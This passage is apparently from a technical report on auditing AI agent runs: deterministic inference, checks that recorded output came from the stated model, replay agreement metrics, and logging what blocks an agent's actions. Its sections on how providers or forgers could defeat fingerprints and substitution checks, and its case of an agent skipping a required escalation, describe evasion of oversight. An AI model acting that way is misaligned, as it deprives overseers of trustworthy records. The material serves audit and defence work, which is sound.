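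The server must also cut prompts at points that don't depend on the other prompts it is reading. In LMSYS's example, SGLang reads up to 8,192 tokens per load and has two prompts of 6,000 tokens each. Filling the first load completely would cut the second prompt at a point that depends on the length of the first. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens and leaves the rest of the prompt for the next load.

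### The cost in speed

In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, one GPU running an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary kernels. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, which is still 62% longer than with ordinary kernels. The company had not tried hard to optimise the code.

LMSYS reduced the slowdown from deterministic mode in SGLang to an average of 34.35% with two attention kernels, FlashInfer and FlashAttention 3. Slowdowns with these kernels ranged from 24% to 46%. With a third kernel, written in Triton, the slowdown was 45% to 55%. In these tests, one prompt that gave up to 18 different outputs over 50 ordinary trials gave a single output in deterministic mode. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because the slowdown was significant.

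The average may understate the slowdown on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival method, finds that a single request for deterministic output forces the whole batch through the slower kernels. In its test, throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second, for everyone on the server.

A company has to use batch-invariant kernels in the original run as well as in the replay for an auditor. These kernels add numbers in their own fixed order, which may differ from the order other kernels used in the original run. The company therefore has to accept the slowdown on all the traffic it may one day have to repeat.

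Researchers are looking for ways to repeat output exactly with less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) relies on a weaker property called position invariance. A request's result may depend on the size of the batch, but not on its place in the batch or on the other requests. The server pads each batch with filler to a repeatable size, so it can keep most of the faster kernels. LLM-42 generates text quickly, checks it with a computation of fixed size and rolls back to the point where the results differ.

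### How well the serving software repeats in 2026

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another widely used open-source server. Under their definition of determinism, two requests with the same prompt, model, configuration and initial sampler state must get bit-for-bit identical scores at every output position that both requests reach. A server can meet this definition and still give wrong output, for example by always returning the same meaningless token.

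The tests changed four things that should not affect the scores: the batch, how the server split the prompt into chunks, whether it processed a text all at once or generated it token by token, and whether it reused cached results. The table shows how many comparisons gave exactly matching scores.

| Model | Server and attention kernel | Batch | Chunks | Reading or generating | Cache reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
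| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, either kernel | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, Triton | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
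| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Triton | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |

The Gemma results look bad for software with a deterministic mode, but the table doesn't show how often ordinary requests would fail, because the prompts were random tokens with lengths chosen to sit near the points where the software changes its method. A mismatch in the scores also changes the text only if it changes which token is chosen. Qin and colleagues trace part of the mismatch to FlashAttention 3. In some of Gemma's layers, attention covers only a window of recent tokens, and FlashAttention 3 decides how to handle that window from the longest request in the batch. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation of its deterministic mode, lists Gemma 2 among the models its developers have tested, but not Gemma 3.

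The table still shows that a deterministic mode that works for one model may fail for another, so the company should test its own combination of model, kernel and settings. The "reading or generating" column matters if the auditor wants to check a recorded draft by feeding the whole text through the model at once, which takes less computation than generating it again. With SGLang's Triton kernel, this check would almost always give slightly different scores from the original run, even if nothing was wrong with the record.

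Qin and colleagues built a server called Vosti, whose results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. They also wrote a computer-checked proof that batching and caching cannot change Vosti's scores if the compiler and the GPU behave correctly. The proof of the main engine is 64,952 lines long, compared with 14,043 lines of working code. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and runs only on a single GPU.

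Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. In some designs each expert has limited capacity, so a token's route can depend on the other requests in the batch. In September 2025 LMSYS supported only models without experts, but SGLang's current documentation includes a setup for a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3. vLLM lists several mixture-of-experts models as tested, including DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, though it still describes its batch-invariance feature as a beta. vLLM's list of planned work, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, includes speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, with the remark that "this might be hard".

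Large models also need several GPUs, each of which computes part of every sum. Two parts give the same total in either order, but with four or more GPUs the order matters, so vLLM adds the parts in a fixed order and turns off some faster methods. This makes the output repeatable on one arrangement of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, an ICML paper, points out that the output can still change with the number of GPUs, even at temperature zero. *CoRun* mentions a remedy called Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, which add within and between GPUs according to one fixed tree. Without such a remedy, a company that ran its agent on eight GPUs can't expect an auditor's four-GPU server to reproduce the email.

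vLLM supports batch invariance on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, and a separate edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* covers Huawei's Ascend products. This means that each kind of chip can repeat its own results, not that an AMD chip will reproduce the output of an NVIDIA one. Thinking Machines Lab warns that even a different version of PyTorch may change the numbers. For exact re-execution, the auditor needs the same type and number of GPUs and the same software as the original run.

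### What an auditor can get from a hosted model

Most companies rent access to a model and cannot choose its kernels. For some years OpenAI offered a partial substitute. Its *Advanced usage* guide says that developers can get "(mostly) deterministic" output from the Chat Completions interface by sending the same seed and settings each time. The response includes a system fingerprint, which OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes as an identifier for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration. If the fingerprint changes, an auditor knows that the conditions may have changed. But Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI models on its Azure service, warns that responses often vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same.

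These controls are disappearing from newer products. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top_p (a setting that limits the choice to the most probable tokens). It also returns no token probabilities, which would have shown the auditor where two tokens nearly tied. An agent on Astra has to call its tools through the newer Responses API. Two user posts on OpenAI's forum, *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API* and *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, report that this interface has no seed, and the second adds that OpenAI has marked the older interface's seed as deprecated. Forum posts are weak evidence, so an auditor should confirm this with OpenAI. If the users are right, the company in the email example could neither turn off random sampling nor record the seed behind it.

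Anthropic has also reduced developers' control over sampling. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* stated that Claude Opus 4.1 accepted either a temperature or a top_p value, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts neither. A developer's blog post, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), reports that any non-default value causes an error, and that Anthropic says temperature zero never guaranteed identical output. A limited search found no seed parameter for Claude.

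The error is at least visible, whereas OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, says that it ignores these settings for Opus 4.7. A company that uses OpenRouter could have a log full of requests at temperature zero, and an auditor might reasonably conclude that the agent ran without random sampling, even though the setting had no effect.

Version identifiers are easier to get, but some are much more useful than others. A dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one snapshot of a model. The name chat-latest refers to whichever model OpenAI currently assigns to it, and the company changed that model on 6 August and 7 October 2026. A log that contains only this name doesn't identify the model, though its timestamp may help. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists separate identifiers for requests that stay within a region such as the EU and for requests that may run anywhere.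 These narrow down where the hardware is but don't give its exact location.

A provider can also change how a model behaves without changing its name. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised affected customers to rerun their evaluations. An auditor who reran an image task from the week before the fix would use the same model name but get different image processing.

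Providers eventually shut their models down. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December, sixteen months after the date in its name. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, while preview models may get only two weeks. Its own list shows shorter notice for some models, including three months for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data are shut down at the same time as the underlying model.

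If the customer's complaint about the email led to a court case two years later, the auditor could still play back the recorded run. Re-executing it would probably require a replacement model, and a different draft from that model would not be evidence about the original. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to rent dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, so a company that expects a dispute should ask about this before the shutdown date. A company that runs an open-weight model can store the weights, the software and a suitable GPU, and decide how long re-execution stays possible.

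## What can be checked when a model's output does not repeat

An auditor of the email run who lacks the original hardware, software or model cannot expect to get the same draft again. The auditor can still check whether the recorded draft plausibly came from the model named in the log, and measure how often the agent does the same thing when run several times on the same case. Both results are statistical, so they mean little unless they are reported with the number of tokens or runs used.

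### Checking a recorded draft against the stated model

To check the draft, the auditor feeds the recorded prompt and draft into the stated model and collects the scores it computes at every position, without having it generate new text. According to *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing model providers, the check has to follow the recorded text because nothing after the first changed token would be comparable if the model generated its own version. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that processing existing text is also faster than generating it, often handling three to five times as many tokens per second.

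The simplest test, cross-entropy, averages the log probability that the model assigns to each recorded token. Text from a different model will usually get a worse average. But many texts have similar averages, so a good result is weak evidence that the model produced the recorded text.

The test becomes much stricter if the log contains the random seed. If the server adds random noise to the scores, as SGLang does, the auditor can then generate the same noise again. For token i the total of score and noise is

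aᵢ = zᵢ + T · gᵢ

where zᵢ is the score, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. The auditor works out which token has the highest total and subtracts the total of the token in the log. If they are the same token, this margin is zero.

Suppose again that only two tokens are realistic, with scores of 5 and 4, at temperature 1. If the noise is 0.30 for the first and 1.29 for the second, the totals are 5.30 and 5.29, so the sampler should have picked the first. If the log contains the second, the margin is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the second token's noise were −1.00 instead, its total would be 3.00 and the margin would be 2.30, which is much harder to explain. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with the correct settings and checked it on the same type of GPU, 99.9% of the margins were 0.12 or less.

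Even so, a single odd token does not prove that a run was incorrect. In those same correct runs, about four tokens in 10,000 were missing from the verifier's shortlist of candidates because rounding had moved them just outside the cut-off. The check therefore caps extreme margins and averages over many tokens. The auditor sets the threshold for a suspicious average by first running the stated model on trusted machines, then choosing a value that flags, say, only 1% of correct batches. *IMMACULATE* instead uses an idealised run in full-precision arithmetic as its baseline, from which a correct run should differ by a small and predictable amount.

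### How much text the check needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models, each with several deliberate faults. With the right seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three to check. The scores count only thresholds that flag at most 1% of correct batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that faulty and correct batches are perfectly separated.

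| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | Cache stored in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

A customer email of 150 words is roughly 200 tokens. A check on that much text would almost certainly expose a draft generated with a different seed, would have a fair chance of exposing 4-bit weights, and would reveal almost nothing about the cache. Small faults take more text to detect because a slightly degraded model usually picks the same tokens as the original. An auditor can pool thousands of tokens from the company's log, but the result then applies to the whole batch, not to the disputed email.

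A forger who changed three or four words of a recorded draft might also escape detection. Karvonen and colleagues did not test edited records. In the closest fault they tested, 1% of tokens were chosen at random from the two most likely candidates. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard average did not detect this fault, but a version that counted only the most extreme margins detected it with 10,000 tokens. An edit that put in an unlikely word would probably be easier to detect, but still hard to catch in one short email.

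The apparent complete failure in the temperature column depends on what the auditor accepts as correct. These figures pool correct runs from two types of GPU, which widens the range of normal margins. When both sides used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. One correctly configured setup, which ran the model through the HuggingFace library, produced margins about as large as those from the 8-bit cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline. A company and its auditor should agree on how much deviation is acceptable before a dispute arises.

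Without the seed, the auditor has to use cross-entropy instead. This test needs about five to ten times as much text to detect faults such as reduced precision, and a provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average cross-entropy looks right. At temperature zero, the auditor needs no seed and checks that each recorded token had the highest score or close to it. But a dishonest provider could serve the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

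Karvonen and colleagues tried the temperature-zero version on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens each. Groq's results were close to the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra turned out to use an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explains much of their deviation. An alarm therefore shows that something differs from the auditor's reference, but the auditor must investigate further to find out whether it is the model, the prompt or the settings.

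The auditor needs only one pass through the model for each text, and a random sample of texts is enough to detect a fault that affects everything a provider serves.

### Fingerprints taken during the original run

If the provider saves some of the model's internal numbers while it generates the text, the auditor can learn more from fewer tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the numbers in the model's last layer, just before the model computes the scores. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of these per token, which take up 8,192 bytes. Once every 32 tokens, TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest, because rounding affects large values least, and encodes them in 258 bytes.

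The auditor later runs the recorded text through the model and compares the new values with the stored ones. The record passes if at most 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives their rough size, and the remaining digits are close. Correct runs had at most 28 such differences across different GPUs and attention kernels. When Ong and colleagues checked one model's output against another model, at least 125 exponents differed.

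Ong and colleagues also tested hidden instructions, such as a short one telling the model to praise tacos, and found at least 67 differences. After automatic compaction, a fingerprint of the shortened conversation should likewise fail to match the full prompt in the company's log. But they tested only added instructions, and they warn that small changes to a prompt are harder to detect.

TOPLOC had no false alarms and no misses in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at error figures from the same experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than if they had set the thresholds beforehand. They also found little separation between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

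Creating the TOPLOC fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token on a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. A cryptographic proof that the provider performed the computation correctly offers the strongest guarantee, but it takes much longer. Ong and colleagues estimate that with zkLLM, a system for such proofs, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check. TOPLOC is already in use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model across many untrusted computers, describes checks that run up to 100 times faster than generation. Validators can save more time by checking a random selection of batches. The computers' operators don't know which batches will be checked, so they have a reason to do all the work properly.

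Karvonen and colleagues propose a similar fingerprint that separated 4-bit from 16-bit weights almost perfectly with only two tokens, which would make a single short email checkable. They also point out that a provider could defeat any such fingerprint by writing whatever text it liked, running it through the correct model and saving the perfect fingerprint that results. The fingerprint therefore doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. If the auditor suspects that somebody invented the first draft after the complaint, the seed is better evidence, because the invented words would also have to match what the sampler would have picked with that seed.

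### When the weights are secret

All of these checks require the model's weights, so only the provider can run them on a closed model such as Claude or GPT. Providers have their own reasons to do so, such as finding faults in their own systems. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

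An outside auditor of a closed model can only compare its behaviour with known samples. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) investigates whether one-word answers to trivial prompts are stable enough to serve as a model's fingerprint. It also cites an earlier study by Gao and colleagues, which found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not fit the published weights.

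*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tests whether another model took over during a conversation by comparing each recorded turn with fresh answers from the claimed model. In tests where open models stood in for the claimed one, the two better scoring methods detected 89% to 95% of substitutions within four turns, using four fresh answers per turn, and wrongly flagged 2% to 7% of honest conversations. A score based on a classifier mostly ignored harmless changes such as a different temperature, whereas one based on token probabilities tested the exact configuration. The classifier score is therefore better for checking which model answered, and the token-probability score for checking whether the company used the settings it claims.

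*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 92.5%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, when a provider replaced a large Qwen model with a smaller one. The detection rate was only 69% for one pair of models. The method can reject the claim that a particular model answered, but it cannot identify the model that did.

An auditor who expects a dispute should collect reference answers for these methods before the provider shuts the model down.

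### Comparing repeated runs

Even if the recorded draft certainly came from the stated model, the agent might act differently next time. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore reports how often a hosted model repeats its action, instead of claiming that replay is exact. The Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), which Raffi Khatchadourian of IBM describes in *Replayable Financial Agents*, applies the same idea by running an agent several times on one case and comparing the records at five levels.

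| What DFAH compares | A difference it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The final decision | The agent quarantines a record in one run and repairs it in another |
| Which tools the agent used | One run includes a lookup that another lacks |
| The order of the tools, with repeats | The agent makes the same lookup twice, or earlier |
| Tools and their inputs | The agent looks up a different customer |
| Tools, inputs and results | The same lookup returns something else |

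Two runs that use tools in the same order must also use the same tools, but runs can use the same tools in different orders. Whether the runs reach the same decision is a separate check, because two runs can use the same tools and still end differently.

The auditor has to choose the level at which to compare outputs, and Mandl and colleagues suggest doing this before the run. They call two results y and y′ equivalent when π(y) = π(y′), where π picks out the properties that later steps depend on. If the only question is whether an email contains an account number, two differently worded drafts without one are equivalent.

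DFAH's main measure is case unanimity, the share of cases in which all the runs match:

U = (1 / |Q|) Σ 1[φ(R₁) = φ(R₂) = … = φ(Rₖ)]

The sum covers every case in the set Q. R₁ to Rₖ are the records of a case's k runs, φ keeps only the part of each record to be compared, and 1[…] equals 1 if all these parts are identical and 0 otherwise. A score of 84% means that all k runs agreed in 84% of cases, not that 84% of runs agreed.

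*Replayable Financial Agents* applies this to 2,957 recorded executions in 12 configurations, each pairing one model with one task. The two tasks are invented and have 50 cases each. In compliance triage, the agent dismisses, investigates or escalates an alert about a transaction. In data operations, it repairs, escalates or quarantines a faulty record. The models are from 2025 or slightly earlier, and newer models have since replaced them. The table gives unanimity for data operations.

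| Model | Runs per case | Decision | Which tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 94% | 76% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 (25 cases) | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84% of cases but its sequence of tools in only 26%. A vendor could truthfully report either number as the agent's repeatability. In compliance triage, GPT-OSS 20B repeated its sequence more often than its decision, in 92% of cases compared with 86%.

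Many of the differences may be harmless, since an agent can often make two lookups in either order, but one in case DQ-001 may not be. Claude Sonnet 4 received a trade record with a negative price, and all three runs ended with the label "quarantine". In the first run, the agent read the details, looked up past fixes twice, checked the reference data and called the tool that escalates a case to a person. In the other two, it checked the reference data sooner, looked up past fixes three times and never called the escalation tool. The log doesn't show whether the escalation went through. But if company policy required a person to review such records, two of the three runs would have broken it, and no one could tell from the labels.

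### Why a score needs the number of runs

Suppose an agent gives one label with 90% probability and another with 10%, independently on each run. The chance that all k runs agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. The agent is the same in both tests, and the score is lower for eight runs only because there are more chances for a disagreement.

A replay score can't be interpreted properly without the number of runs. In the table, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS 20B both have 84% unanimity on decisions, but Claude's score is over three runs and GPT-OSS's is over eight. If every case behaved like the two-label example, Claude's 84% would correspond to a 94% chance of the usual label in each run, and its score would fall to about 63% over eight runs. GPT-OSS's would rise to about 94% over three. The true gap is probably smaller, because some cases are easy and almost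 never vary, but GPT-OSS still looks more consistent.

The choice of formula matters just as much. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later study, measures the share of runs that match the most common result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4's sequence agreement in data operations is 67.3%, compared with 26% when only cases where all three sequences match are counted. Both figures fit the same results: all three sequences matched in 13 of the 50 cases, two matched in 25, and all three differed in 12. An auditor should therefore check which formula produced a reported agreement figure.

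### Measurements on newer models

In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the same 100 cases, and this time recorded the inputs and results of every tool call. The table shows the average share of runs that match the most common result, with Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

| Model | Decision | Order of tools | Tools, inputs and results |
|---|---|---|---|
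| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.3% | 73.3% | not recorded |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was no more repeatable than its predecessor. The settings and software also changed between the two studies, so the model may not have caused the small drop in tool agreement. Khatchadourian excluded any case in which one of the three records was unusable, which removed 30 of the 600 new runs. The exclusions left Claude Sonnet 5 with 44 cases in data operations, one fewer than the planned minimum.

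Runs that called the same tools sometimes differed in the inputs they passed. In case DQ-003, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated the case each time. In the first run, it searched the earlier fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, so it escalated without seeing the entry on 50 similar cases that it found in the other two runs. It also worded its reason for escalating differently every time, and exact matching counts each wording as a different path. The last column therefore overstates the differences that matter.

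Averages can hide the cases an auditor most needs to see. For Qwen 2.5 7B, average agreement over eight runs was 99.625% for both decisions and tool sequences, so the average gap between them was zero. In case DQ-011, all eight decisions were to repair the record automatically, but one run ended before the agent called the repair tool. In another case only the decision varied, and the two cases cancelled out in the average gap.

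An agent can be highly repeatable when it has little freedom. In one reconciliation task, every case required the same four tools. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, running locally, repeated their decisions and complete tool records across eight runs of every case with usable records. Mandl and colleagues describe a study by Dhage that also supports this. Several restrictions on an agent had mixed effects, but most configurations became fully reproducible once software also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before it could call a tool.

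### How replay records go wrong

Khatchadourian also reports where the records in the DFAH studies failed. When the software could not find a valid decision in the agent's answer, it filled in the last label on the list without marking it as a default. That label was "investigate" for compliance and "quarantine" for data operations. Two unreadable answers would therefore count as agreement. The three matching labels in case DQ-001 were all "quarantine", and the log does not show whether the model or the software produced each one.

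Gemini 2.0 Flash's decisions agreed more often than its tool sequences, by 5 percentage points. Khatchadourian calculates that this gap would disappear if 16 of the model's 300 labels were defaults given to unreadable answers, in the least favourable pattern. The actual number of defaults is unknown. The later runs treat unreadable answers as invalid and exclude those cases.

Because of a second fault, the software rewrote the logs when decisions varied between runs of a case, replacing the tool outputs with empty lists. Nobody can now check what information the agent had in these cases, which are the ones an investigator would most want to examine. The logs also listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests had not set a temperature, so the models ran at the provider's default.

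An empty record can also produce a perfect score. Granite 3.3 never called a tool in compliance triage, so its tool sequences were 100% unanimous only because they were all empty. Khatchadourian tested this problem directly in September 2026, using 48 runs in which every decision and tool call repeated. He deleted the first call from every record in one test and all the calls in another. Agreement stayed at 100% both times because the same calls were missing from each record.

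A check for required tools flagged only the 24 runs in which the tools were compulsory. Comparing each record with a separate log, kept by the component that runs the tools, flagged all 48. In the email example, a recorder that always dropped the mail filter's refusals would produce consistent records of an agent that seemed never to have been blocked, and the auditor would need a second log to notice the omission. The comparison could still fail if both logs missed the same event, which is a real possibility in Khatchadourian's setup, where the same program produced both.

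### A wrong decision can repeat perfectly

Agreement between runs shows that an agent is consistent, not that it is right. In one case, CAP-08, the rule required the agent to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more between two accounts, and the difference was 2,000 cents. Granite 4.1 wrongly answered "investigate" in all three runs and scored 100% on every measure of agreement.

The same thing happened when Khatchadourian gave two model-based gates 108 invented banking situations, three times each, and compared their verdicts with written rules. One gate used a general language model, and the other used Jev, a model that chooses allow, block or review from a fixed list.

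| | General model | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between repeated verdicts | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with the same wrong verdict all three times | 9 of 101 | 46 of 105 |
| Permitted actions blocked | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |
| Actions allowed although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |

An auditor who looked only at repeatability would choose Jev, which was wrong far more often than the general model. Some of Jev's errors are less serious because they only confuse "block" with "review", which the table counts as an error even though both stop the action. Jev also allowed none of the forbidden actions, while the general model allowed two. Khatchadourian could not confirm that every answer was freshly computed, so stored responses may have made either gate look more repeatable than it was.

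If the auditor knows the correct outcome, it is better to measure repeated success. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends keeping this separate from agreement and gives pᵏ as the chance that an agent with success probability p succeeds in all k independent runs. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets all eight runs right only 43% of the time. To measure repeated success for the mail filter, the auditor would test it on drafts that people have already judged against the company's rules. Running it ten times on the disputed email would show whether it lets that email through every time, but the auditor would still have to read the email and the rule to decide whether it should.

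## Identifying what blocked an action

An auditor can read the rule that stopped the first draft only if the log records which rule it was. The email example has one filter and one refusal, but at least six things can stop an agent's action. The model may decline to help. A safety classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers, may stop the model. A permission rule may reject a tool call, or a person may refuse to approve it. A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses an agent can reach, may make a command fail after it starts. Or something may break, such as a network connection.

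### The trace each kind of block leaves

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can send a record of its activity to a company's own log. The table combines the events in Anthropic's *monitoring usage* with the response format in its *Refusals and fallback*. The sandbox row is an inference: the permission system has already accepted a command by the time a sandbox stops it.

| Where the action stops | What the log normally contains | What stays unclear |
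|---|---|---|
| The model declines | A refusal event, or just an ordinary answer | Whether the model or a classifier declined |
| A safety classifier | A refusal event, sometimes with a policy area | Which version of the classifier ran |
| A permission rule | A "reject" decision from "config" or "hook" | Which rule applied |
| A person | A "reject" decision from "user_reject" or "user_abort" | What the person knew, and why they refused |
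| A sandbox or network limit | An "accept" decision, then a failed result | Whether a restriction or a fault caused the failure |
| A plain error | An error event, or a failed result | Whether the action partly took effect |

An auditor who searches only for errors will miss many blocked actions. Classifier refusals arrive as successful responses, so Claude Code logs no error. A rejected tool call never runs, so the log contains a decision for it but no result.

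OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, keeps a similar record. According to a developer's blog post, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), it logs each tool decision as approved, denied or aborted and gives the source as either the configuration or the user. It also logs the approval policy and sandbox mode at the start of a session, which helps an auditor interpret later failures. But "configuration" doesn't identify the specific rule behind a decision. The fields that Anthropic lists for Claude Code's decisions don't include a rule identifier or policy version either.

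Refusals by the model are the hardest to separate from other causes of a blocked action. According to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a classifier block and a refusal by the model both end with the stop reason "refusal", and a category field identifies the classifier. However, that field can be permanently empty when a refusal fits no named category. A model may also decline in polite prose, in which case the response would presumably end with "end_turn", the stop reason that Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives for any answer the model completes naturally.

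Claude Code's log omits some of the detail in the response. It includes the refusal category only if an administrator turns on logging of tool details, and it covers only four of the service's five current categories. A refusal in the newest category, "general_harms", therefore looks the same in the log as a refusal without a category. Other software may give the block a different name. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records the stop reason for the same classifier refusal as "content_filter". An auditor who combines logs from several tools needs a list of which labels mean the same thing.

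### Blocks that users and auditors may not notice

When a classifier declines a request, Anthropic's service can pass it to another Claude model and return that model's answer, so the user may never learn about the refusal. The response names the model that answered and includes a marker with the model that declined and the refusal category. Claude Code logs a refusal event with a flag showing that another model took over, but without the category. A company that kept only the event log would therefore know that a classifier had stopped the first model, but not why.

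For about an hour, the service usually sends further requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. No model declines these requests, so the marker is missing from these turns. An auditor who examined only one of them might assume that the company had chosen the second model. Only the model's name and a list of attempts in the billing data show the change.

A classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through. If the service is streaming the text to the user, the second model continues from the first model's partial text, so a single email could contain text from both models. If the service sends the answer all at once, it leaves out the partial text, and only a token count shows that the first model wrote anything.

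A gate can change an action instead of stopping it. If the mail filter replaced the account number with asterisks and let the first draft through, the sent email would look as though the agent had written it that way. An auditor would need both the original draft and the sent email to notice the change.

Companies can add their own checks to Claude Code with hooks, small programs that run before and after each tool call. A recorder built on these hooks would miss calls to end a conversation, which Anthropic says skip them. According to Anthropic's reference, denials in the agent's automatic mode trigger a separate event, which the recorder would also have to capture.

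### The fields of a suppression event

The table lists the fields a suppression event needs, using the first email draft as the example. The last column relates each field to Nian and colleagues' five-part audit verdict, which covers action, context, compliance, responsibility and integrity. Integrity has no row because it protects the whole log.

| Field | Entry for the first draft | Part of the verdict |
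|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | The full draft, the recipient and the command to send it | Action |
| Deciding component | The mail filter and its version | Responsibility |
| Rule and version | The rule on account numbers, version 12 | Compliance |
| Inputs to the decision | The draft, and the customer record the filter compared it with | Compliance |
| Verdict | Block | Context |
| Responsible person | The rule's owner; no employee reviewed this draft | Responsibility |
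| Link to the next attempt | The identifier of the second draft | Context |

The verdict field needs at least four values besides "allow". "Block" means the action did not happen. "Change" means a different action happened, and the entry should include both actions. "Defer" means a person must decide, so the auditor should expect a later entry with the decision. "Error" means the gate failed, and the entry must record whether the action went ahead unchecked.

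Claude Code's log supplies some of these fields. Its trace records redact tool inputs by default, so the proposed action is visible only if an administrator has enabled them. A user account often identifies the person, but in shared chat channels the agent works under an organisation-wide identity, and Anthropic warns against using the user fields to work out who gave it the task. Events that follow from one prompt share an identifier, so an auditor can group a rejected call with later attempts but must infer which calls were retries. A company can fill some of the gaps with hooks. Claude Code passes each hook the same tool-call identifier that it writes in its log, so the hook can store its rule and version under that identifier.

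Good attribution also helps a company find its own mistakes. Aegis, the firewall that Nian and colleagues built, stopped all 48 attacks in their test but wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Someone who knows which rule flagged each of the six can correct that rule without loosening the others.

A missing field can leave a policy undecidable, as when a log shows an approval but not which draft the employee approved. Nian and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1, in which ⊥ means undecidable. If every record in a log L that could help decide a policy π lacks a field that π needs, then

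π(L) = ⊥

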